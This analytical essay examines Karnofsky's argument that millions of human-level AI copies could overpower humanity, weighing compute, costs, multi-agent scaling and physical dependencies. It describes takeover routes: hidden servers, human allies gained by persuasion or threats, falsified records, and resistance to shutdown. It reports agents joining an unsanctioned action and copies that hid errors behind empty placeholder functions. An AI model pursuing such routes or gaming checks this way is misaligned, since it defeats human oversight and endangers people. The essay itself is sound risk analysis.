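When training ends, the developer still has the computers it used. Karnofsky imagines a first human-level system in about 2036, able to do anything a person can do working remotely. He takes his estimates of the computing it would need from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. On these figures, the training hardware could run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US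 armed forces.

The number of copies could then grow, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run the model more cheaply. Karnofsky thinks there could eventually be billions of them, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

He considers resources as well as headcount, writing that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". He says he is assuming the copies would coordinate against people. He answers the objection that people could switch off the servers by saying that the copies could find human allies to rent other servers for them.

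### The arithmetic of a training run

The calculation behind the several hundred million is short:

copies = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Researchers measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In his footnotes, Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this equals about 320 million copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy running continuously for a year.

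Real training runs have been much smaller. The largest in the published estimates of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing used for AI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. For a run of that size, the same formula gives about 160,000 copy-years, a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Newer models may have used more, but developers rarely publish the number. Epoch finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would come in about 2030, several years before Karnofsky's date.

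The amount of computing needed to run one copy is just as important and even less certain, since nobody knows how much a human-level system would need.

| Compute per copy (FLOP per second) | Copy-years from a run of 10³⁰ FLOP | Copy-years from a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | 1.6 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 320 million | 160,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 16,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.2 million | 1,600 |

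Karnofsky uses a running cost that is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. He says his case would be stronger if he used the report's central estimates throughout, although human-level AI would then arrive later.

A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so a copy that runs continuously at the same speed does the work of more than four employees. But developers usually use less of their chips' capacity when running models than when training them, so a count of copies that assumes equal use is too high. If a developer used 40 percent of capacity in training and 10 percent in running copies, the corrected count would be a quarter as large.

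Oddly, the formula also gives a higher count when training is less efficient. If a developer trained the same model with a hundredth of the computing, Karnofsky's 320 million copies would become 3.2 million, even though the model would be no more expensive to run and more organizations could afford to train one. The count is the number of copies one developer could run on its training hardware, which may be far fewer than the world's chips could run.

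### Counting from the chips in use

Starting from the chips that exist is therefore more informative. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published in October 2025, estimates that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. These chips performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day in total. The table assumes that other chips do as much useful work per H100-equivalent.

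| Chips | Copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips for running models, autumn 2025 | 1.2 million | 120,000 |
| Half of OpenAI's chips, end of 2025 | 2.1 million | 210,000 |
| All AI chips operating worldwide, end of 2025 | 29–39 million | 2.9–3.9 million |

The second row uses Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and used about half of its computing that year to run models. The world total of 12 to 16 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

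Even if every AI chip in the world had been running human-level copies, each using as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, there would have been fewer than 40 million copies, less than 1 percent of the working-age population. But the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, it could run about 300 million such copies by the end of 2027. Epoch doubts that growth can continue at this pace for long, because annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion.

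All of these figures depend on how much computing is counted as one person, which varies enormously by method. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, and converts that output into an equivalent number of workers in two ways. It also considers an older method based on estimates of the brain's computing power.

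| What counts as one worker | Workers OpenAI could deploy |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, an estimate for the human brain | about 100,000 |
| The tokens GPT-5 needs to do a person's day of software tasks (0.8 to 8 million) | 2.4–24 million |
| The tokens a person would produce by thinking for eight hours (240,000) | 80 million |

Epoch combines the two token methods into an estimate of 7 million AI workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The same company's chips could therefore equal the workforce of a city or a large country. Epoch stresses that these AI workers could do only tasks AI could already do, so they could not replace 7 million employees.

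The middle method also gives a rough check on Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run an AI. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Spread over an eight-hour day, the software tasks would then take between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ is towards the high end of that range, so it wasn't unreasonably low for work that a model can do. A system able to do everything a remote worker does might need much more.

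In *Compute as People*, a personal blog post, Milkweed calculates that an H100 could do an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks that models could already do. By this estimate, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2024 could do the work of at most 8 million people at any moment, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers.

### Many copies or fast ones

A developer can also choose to run fewer copies at a higher speed. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. Many copies can share one reading, so running them together is efficient, but each copy has to wait for the others. A few copies spread over many chips can work much faster, though their total output is lower.

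Dean (2025) estimates in *Compute Forecast* that 1,000 specialized chips of a kind he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each at one extreme, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each at the other. The fast copies are 30 times as quick, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as much text. The developer therefore partly chooses the number of copies, and that number is a poor measure of how much work they can do unless their speed is also known.

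Dean wrote this forecast for AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 about a company called OpenBrain. He expects the leading developer to run 300,000 copies for research in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of that year, using only 6 percent of its computing. His summary gives about a million. In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that writes software, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. If the work could be divided perfectly, that would match the output of 1.5 million such programmers at normal speed.

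Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, relies even less on headcount. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that the computers used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He concludes that such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. The 50 million figure is only an illustration, and it is less than 1 percent of the world's population. His argument therefore depends on how much more capable and faster the copies are than people, whereas Karnofsky tries to make his case without relying on those advantages.

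### What a copy costs to run

Karnofsky wrote before OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they usually do better when they reason for longer. A developer can therefore make a model more capable by spending more on inference compute, the computing power used to run it. This weakens Karnofsky's premise that running a model is cheap.

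*Scaling inference*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes Karnofsky's figure of 320 million copies on grounds of cost. OpenAI's o3 model, in its most expensive setting, cost about $3,000 per task on a test of visual puzzles that ordinary people can often solve. If the first human-level systems are that expensive, the post argues, a developer could not run hundreds of millions of them. It estimates that leading models will cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected, which would reduce the number of copies to 320,000.

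Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) states that if each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that multiplying inference compute by ten improves a model about as much as multiplying training by five.

Suppose a developer wants the improvement that ten times as much training would bring. Training a larger model would take ten times the hardware. Each copy might need about three times as much computing to run, so the training hardware could run about three times as many copies as before. If the developer gets the same improvement from longer reasoning with the same hardware, each copy needs about 27 times as much computing, and the number of copies falls by 96 percent.

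An AI copy adds to the surplus only if its work is worth more than the computing it runs on, just as a peasant adds to it only by producing more than he needs to live. Forethought thinks there may be a period when human-level systems cost more than the people they could replace. During that period, adding copies would lose money, and the copies could not pay for their own growth, which Karnofsky expects them to do.

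Falling prices have since weakened this objection. *Scaling inference* itself notes that running costs were falling about tenfold a year, and AI 2027 cites an average of about fiftyfold a year for a given level of capability. A system that is 1,000 times too expensive would become affordable in three years at the first rate and in less than two at the second. By October 2025, Epoch estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

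In a reply to the LessWrong post, the writer Gwern gives one reason for the decline. Developers can use a slow, expensive model to solve problems, then train the next model on the solutions so that it reaches similar answers with much less computation. However, the newest systems keep getting more expensive, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026, according to Epoch. The cost objection is therefore strong just after a capability first appears and much weaker a few years later.

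### From headcount to power

Karnofsky's conclusion may hold with far fewer copies than he estimates. An organization would struggle to find useful work for hundreds of millions of new employees within a year, and a few thousand copies looking for security flaws or designing a weapon might be more dangerous than millions doing office work. Karnofsky also considers a world where people deliberately run very few human-level systems, and argues that a single one could break into servers, copy itself, earn money and rent more computers. So showing that his count is a thousand times too high would not refute him, because the danger could come from skill, access and growth instead.

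In his main argument, though, he infers comparable power from comparable numbers. He writes that humanity would have a civilization-level problem if it faced hostile systems with human-like skills and "a population in the same ballpark as (or larger than) that of all humans". Qing China's defeat by Britain shows that this inference can fail even when the people on both sides have similar abilities.

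The copy count supplies only P in the product P × m × d × q. Karnofsky assumes that the copies have human-level skill, which covers part of q, the effectiveness of each soldier. He also assumes that they coordinate, which sets m, the mobilized share, close to 100 percent, while France reached 13 to 16 percent at the height of the First World War. But even perfectly united copies might need to keep many of their number in paid work to cover server costs, much as an army needs farmers. The share of the force that reaches the fight, d, would depend on what the copies owned or controlled outside the data centre.

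## How results grow with the number of AI agents

In the product P × m × d × q, a thousand AI copies count as a thousand times as strong as one. That is correct when each copy has a separate job, such as answering a different customer. When many copies work on the same problem, the gain can be anywhere from nothing to a thousandfold, and three formulas explain most of the variation.

### Repeated attempts, shared errors and serial steps

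If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An AI agent with a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to in 1,000. Making many attempts works well for tasks like guessing a password, where an attacker knows at once which attempt worked. A thousand war plans may well include a brilliant one, but nobody can tell in advance which one it is.

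Even a fairly good checker may accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones. If 1 percent of answers are right, only about one in six accepted answers will be right, however many attempts the copies make.

Copies of the same model also tend to fail on the same problems. If each attempt at any problem has a 10 percent chance of success, 100 attempts at each will solve nearly all of them. But if the copies always solve the same tenth of the problems and never solve the rest, 100 attempts at each will solve no more problems than one attempt would.

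Copies can also pool their judgments by averaging or voting. If every pair of copies has errors with correlation ρ, the average of n judgments is as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, 1,000 copies are worth about 10 independent judges, and a million copies are worth hardly any more.

The third formula, Amdahl's law, comes from computing. If a share s of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, n copies can finish the job faster than one copy by a factor of at most

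1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n).

If a project would take one copy of an AI agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are spent on steps that must wait for earlier results, ten copies would need at least 19 hours and a thousand would need slightly more than 10.

Multiplying the top and bottom of Amdahl's formula by n gives the formula for shared errors, with s in place of ρ, so one table gives the values for both.

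| ρ or s | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Gustafson's law as a counterpoint, since extra copies of an AI agent can take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. A thousand copies could do a thousand separate 100-hour projects in 100 hours. Extra copies therefore help someone attacking a thousand computer networks much more than they help someone planning a single campaign.

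*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems are inherently serial, such as simulating some physical systems, where each state depends on the one before. For these problems, a developer would do better to run fewer, faster copies.

### Small teams in controlled tests

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately. In others they answered to a coordinator, talked to one another, or did both. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

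| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could build a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting. A team gave the lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, although it needed only the agent that did the crafting.

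Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, and the number of agents had no significant effect of its own. But Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total budget of reasoning steps as a single agent. Their results therefore show whether dividing a fixed budget among agents helps, but provide little evidence about adding copies that bring their own computing power. The small differences in bug fixing and command-line work may also be noise, because each of those tests used only 20 tasks.

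Teams whose agents worked separately did worst on everything except command-line tasks. The program that collected their answers joined them together. It did not take a vote or check which answer was right, and without either step, repeated attempts are of little use.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law by giving teams of one to five agents coding projects with 20 parts each, and varying how many parts depended on earlier ones. When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as one agent. Teams gained the most on projects with mostly independent parts, finishing about 2.2 times as fast, but this was still below the limit under Amdahl's law. On highly serial projects, teams used nearly six times as many tokens for a 13 percent gain in speed.

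Teams that had to divide the work themselves were slower than a single agent, with a median of 0.88 times its speed. Their agents edited the same file at once, overwrote finished work and started on parts that depended on code not yet written. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned parts. But they coped better when one agent was slow, because another could take over its work.

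Some of this overhead grows faster than the team. If every agent talks to every other, 5 agents form 10 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500, while a coordinator needs only one link to each agent. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that token use rose with the square of the number of agents, and that results first improved and then declined. With an older model, Llama 3.1, accuracy on logic and algebra questions was about 27 percent lower with eight agents than with one. In tests of app development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, though a larger team's results might still justify the extra tokens.

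Shared errors limit teams too. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) estimates how many independent sources of information a team is equivalent to. On a reasoning test called ARC, voting teams equivalent to about 1.2 sources answered 81 percent of questions correctly, and teams equivalent to about 1.5 answered 87.5 percent. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a larger team would add independent evidence, so a developer could find out early whether more copies would help.

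Kim and colleagues tested at most four agents and Mieczkowski and colleagues at most five, so their results don't show what thousands would do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined an unsanctioned action in July, which suggests that large groups can coordinate without being told to.

### Rewriting a program in 11 days

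Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun's 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success.

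Sumner used about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days, mostly in successive phases, and the main ones ran 64 copies at once. During error repair, one copy in each group of four wrote a fix, two checked it for mistakes, and the fourth applied the corrections. So only 16 of the 64 were writing fixes, and half were reviewing.

The job was unusually easy to divide because copies could translate the old program's 1,448 files separately. It was also easy to check because Bun already had a test suite with a million checks, written in a third language, that worked on both versions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation itself at about two days. Most of the remaining time went into making the parts work together, starting with fixing some 16,000 errors that kept the program from compiling.

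Two minutes into the full translation, the copies began to interfere with each other. One set aside all the copies' unsaved changes, another restored them, and a third deleted them. Sumner banned the commands that did this. The disk was too small to give each copy its own version of the files, and one slow search could freeze the machine for minutes. Some copies also made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.

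The programmer Simon Willison later found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and concluded that the new Bun is running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). This is good evidence that the translation works, but translating software that already has a test to check the result is close to the best case for using many copies of an AI.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a research project in which several AI agents worked in parallel on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and shared their findings. The score was how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision they closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized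 models.

### Thirty thousand agents

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task while a human supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

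It is much less clear how much this speeds up progress. In a March 2026 poll, the median Anthropic researcher reported producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic also estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that research labour about five times as fast would be enough.

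Under Amdahl's law, the fortyfold and fivefold estimates imply similar shares of project time for labour. A fortyfold gain in labour doubles overall speed if labour takes 51 percent of a project's time, and a fivefold gain does so if labour takes 63 percent. The remaining time might be spent waiting for experiments to run. A small error about labour's share therefore produces a very large error about how many agents it would take to double progress.

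### More code, but few more releases

Researchers outside the AI companies have measured how much of the extra code reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to a September 2026 summary from MIT Sloan. The figures in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, apparently from an earlier version of the same research, show the gain shrinking at each stage. A Harvard study of more than 700 software companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, covered in Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), found a similar pattern.

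| Change with AI agents | MIT and Wharton, early figures | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% | +30% |
| Proposed changes to a program | +65% | +23% |
| Finished output | +20% (releases) | no significant change (features) |

The two studies measure different things, and the Harvard study averages over whole companies, including employees who may hardly use the tools. In both studies, people still had to test and approve the code. At the companies in the Harvard study, the time from proposing a change to adopting it rose by 49 percent, and the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14 percent. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck as its engineers produce more code.

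### Bottlenecks that may not last

Human review is probably the bottleneck most likely to ease. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that AI wrote only 23 percent of review comments at the Harvard study's companies, so it could do more. Chen and Stratton expect the delay to shrink if AI code needs less checking, although their data, which end in March 2026, do not yet show this. Anthropic found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

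Poor coordination may also be temporary. Sumner changed a few instructions, and that stopped his copies from destroying one another's work. In the tests by Mieczkowski and colleagues, one of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not fall significantly short of Amdahl's limit when the researchers assigned the work. Better models and better ways of dividing tasks could probably remove much of the loss, just as extra sidings let Russia run more trains on the same single track.

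Shared errors are harder to remove because copies of one model have the same weights and so the same gaps in knowledge. Giving the copies different information or mixing models from several developers should help. An outside test helps more because it can expose an error that every copy makes, but many important decisions have no such test.

Steps that must be done in order will take longest where each one depends on something outside the computer, such as a laboratory result or a court's decision. Faster models shorten the thinking between those steps, but once that thinking takes little time, neither more copies nor faster ones can finish the project much sooner.

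## Which sources of power AI copies would have and which they would lack

A new AI copy comes with only its model's skills, whereas a country's people already have farmland, workshops, tax offices and barracks, even if these are poor. The table shows what copies would bring to each step from people to power and what they would still need. The word in brackets marks each entry as a fact, an inference from facts, or an assumption.

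| Step | What copies bring | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | No food, childhood or old age (fact) | Chips and electricity for every hour of work (fact) |
| Mobilized share | Nearly every copy, if they act together (assumption) | Enough paid work to cover the cost of servers (inference) |
| Skill | Everything the original model can do (fact) | A remedy for weaknesses that all copies share (inference) |
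| Capital and territory | None (fact) | Property that people sell, rent or lose to them (inference) |
| Taxes and credit | None (fact) | Earnings, theft, or a person willing to borrow for them (inference) |
| Weapons | None, except those that people let them operate (inference) | Factories, or access to other people's weapons (inference) |
| Delivery | Almost instant over a network (fact) | A machine or a person wherever the work is physical (fact) |
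| Replacement | A new copy within minutes (fact) | A year or more to rebuild a large data centre (fact) |

### What it takes to keep a copy running

A copy that runs day and night at human speed does the work of more than four full-time employees. According to Karnofsky in Cold Takes, only about 65 percent of the world's people are of working age. Even if everyone of working age had a full-time job, a hundred copies would work as many hours as about 670 people of all ages.

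AI copies need electricity for as long as they run. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips and can draw 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. If each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is Karnofsky's figure, Colossus 2 could run about 2.7 million copies. Each would use around 350 watts, or 450 with cooling. A person's food supplies about 100 watts. If a human-level copy needed ten times as much computing, it would use ten times as much power.

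The chips cost more than the electricity. Suppose, for illustration, that an H100's worth of computing costs $30,000 and lasts five years. Each copy would then use up about $2,500 worth of chips and $400 worth of electricity a year, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. That would be very cheap for a skilled worker, but chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* projects that demand for computing to run models, particularly agents, will soon outgrow supply if current trends continue. In a shortage, copies working for their own ends would have to outbid paying customers.

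### Coordination and skill

AI copies don't have to grow food, so nearly all of them could join a common effort if they had a common aim. At present, most work on separate tasks for different customers. About 700 of some 1,200 agents, or nearly 60 percent, took part in the unsanctioned action of July 2026. That is far above the share of its population that any country has mobilized, but all of these agents came from one company and were in the same evaluation.

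Some people expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check. Karnofsky is right that this would not help if the systems shared goals that conflicted with those of humans and were willing to cooperate, but whether they would cooperate is the point in dispute. The Song helped the Mongols destroy the Jin, and some AI systems could likewise help people against other systems. Which side each system takes could matter more than how many copies it has.

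Skill spreads among copies far faster than among people. Japan took about thirty years to enrol nearly all its children in school, whereas a developer trains a model once and every copy then has the same abilities. But copies also share the model's flaws. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that institutions relying on the same model may fail together. Any force made up of copies would have the same weakness, since a trick that stopped one would probably stop the rest until someone retrained the model.

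Some of the skills an industrial society needs are not written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and manuals remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers have undocumented knowledge of particular machines. His opponent, Ajeya Cotra of METR, expects developers to train models on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently capable system could work out the rest by trial and error.

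### Living on other people's property

Some developers of leading models, such as Google and SpaceXAI, own very large data centres. But Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rented their computing power from cloud companies in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Copies of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models that acted on their own would therefore depend mostly on hardware owned by those cloud companies.

The hardware that AI copies would run on is also concentrated in a few countries. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The US and Chinese governments could therefore order most of it switched off, if they were willing to accept the consequences. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that AI's current dependence on a few chip suppliers and large data centres would fade if capable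 systems came to need fewer resources.

Copies also cannot tax anyone. Holland could borrow at low interest because its lenders helped govern the province and voted for the taxes that repaid them. A copy has no tax revenue to pledge, and a lender could not take it to court, so a person or company would have to borrow on its behalf. Selling work is a more promising source of money because a copy costs little to run. Weapons are harder to buy unnoticed, but people may give copies access to them. Karnofsky expects AI systems to end up operating drones and robots because their owners find this useful.

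### What happens when a data centre is lost

If fire destroyed the Colossus 2 data center, millions of copies would stop working until they had somewhere else to run. But no skill would be lost as long as someone had the weights stored elsewhere. A trillion weights, at one byte each, fit on a single hard drive. An army that loses 100,000 veterans may need years to train others as good.

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Replacement chips would probably arrive before a new building was finished. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so Colossus 2 holds only about seven weeks' worth of that supply. The owners could replace the chips quickly only if the manufacturers were still willing to sell to them.

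AI computing is spread across many sites. In Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, the five largest have a combined capacity of about 3.9 gigawatts, a quarter of the 15.1 gigawatts at the 96 sites it covers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September that the sites it then covered held 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. If that share still holds, the world total is around 34 gigawatts and the top five have about an eighth of it, so switching them off would leave most of the world's AI running.

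### Human allies and hidden servers

Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down the sites that house most servers if they realized that AI systems were trying to defeat them. The systems would therefore need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They might rent it with money they had earned, in the names of people they had persuaded or threatened. They might instead falsify records so that a company believed its servers were doing ordinary work, or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had enough allies and weapons, he argues, other countries would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states.

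How many copies could hide in this way depends on how much electricity they use. Epoch AI finds large data centres in satellite images and often estimates their capacity from the cooling equipment, but its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that sites using less than 100 megawatts are harder to find. If each copy needed as much computing as Karnofsky assumes, a 50-megawatt site could run about 140,000 copies, more than the roughly 105,000 soldiers Chinggis Khan had in 1211. If each copy needed ten times as much, the site could run 14,000, still more than Britain's army in China.

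Hiding the several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's main argument would be far harder. Running 320 million copies would take about 110 gigawatts, more than three times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres on the estimate above. His reply about hidden servers is therefore plausible for a small, skilled force, but not for a population that rivals humanity. That many copies would have to run mostly in known data centres, whose owners could cut the power. Better chips and more efficient models would raise the number that could hide.

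*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a superintelligence could become so embedded in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would disrupt society, and that it could keep backups in many places. China got similar leverage from rare earths in 2025. Such leverage comes from controlling something others cannot do without, and a single system could have it as easily as a million copies.

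### Borrowing a civilization

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, say that once an AI is capable enough, there will soon be many copies of it. They make this point in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in reply to the objection that conquering the world takes a whole civilization. They estimate that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running in August 2025, comparable to the population of a small nation. But they give little weight to such comparisons because they expect one AI instance to be very different from one person.

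Their more important reply is that an AI system could start with existing computers, factories, robots and DNA-synthesis laboratories and use them to build better ones, so it would not need to build its own industry at first. The historical cases support this. The Mongols got their siege engineers and river fleet from the peoples they conquered, and Britain fought China partly with Indian soldiers and taxes.

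The Mongols won their first battles with their own men, and the East India Company had troops in India before it ruled much territory there. AI copies with no force of their own would have to make their first gains through hacking, trade or persuasion instead. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would find this fairly easy. The history of war can't settle whether they are right, because no army has ever faced an opponent that much more intelligent than itself. Copies with only human abilities would find such gains much harder to make.

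### Robots, mines and repairs

In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone for AI, which an AI population would reach if it could keep copying itself after every human had died. The copies would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct the buildings. She thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. In the Asterisk debate, Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

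Lee bases his view partly on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not widespread. Humanoid robots also lack the touch and dexterity of human hands, and they break down too often. He expects machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while a person does the rest, whether at a mine in Chile or at the top of a telephone pole. Because the remaining tasks are spread across the world, AI systems could not get them done by gathering a few thousand workers in one place.

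For now, the tasks left to humans are essential. In another 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that output in every major sector would still fall to zero without human workers. A tractor similarly helps a farmer grow more but can't run a farm by itself. In the Asterisk debate, she guesses that today's AI population depends on the labour of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

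Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies, so better AI could quickly make them useful. Suppose that 20 million robots could do the necessary work, and that factories build 10,000 this year and double their output every year.

| How long each robot lasts | Years until 20 million are working |
|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 11 |
| One year | 12 |
| One week | 18 |

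Exponential growth makes up for poor durability surprisingly fast, which supports Cotra's view. But in the last row, factories would be building more than a billion robots a year just to keep 20 million at work, and nobody would pay for that. So Lee's point about repairs is mainly about whether the doubling would ever get that far.

Other critics point to the supply chain. Saville (2026) argues that AI data centres depend on parts made with computer-controlled machine tools, and that operators for these tools are becoming scarce. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* points out that a company cannot make more of an advanced product without more of every component, and that any step involving people is slow. These are good reasons to expect delays but weaker reasons to expect permanent limits, because a shortage raises the reward for automating the work.

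An AI system's physical dependence on people protects them better against extinction than against losing control. *Why They Disagree* (2025) records the argument that an AI system unable to maintain itself would die out if civilization collapsed, while some people would survive. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* notes that a system that killed everyone before securing its own supply chain would put itself at risk. But rulers can depend on the people they control, as the Mongols did when they ruled northern China and lived partly on taxes from its farmers.

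Cotra also thinks AI systems could take over while still relying on people for important physical work. She wants researchers to track how many people the systems would need. Bribes and threats might be enough to make a few hundred people obey, but controlling tens of millions would be harder and would require something like a government.

### Why outnumbering AI is little comfort

Wars won by the smaller side are evidence against inferring the power of AI copies from their number, and equally against believing that people are safe because they outnumber the copies. The Qing and the Jin both lost to opponents with far fewer people and soldiers. In both wars, the smaller side was well organized and used the resources of people it had already conquered.

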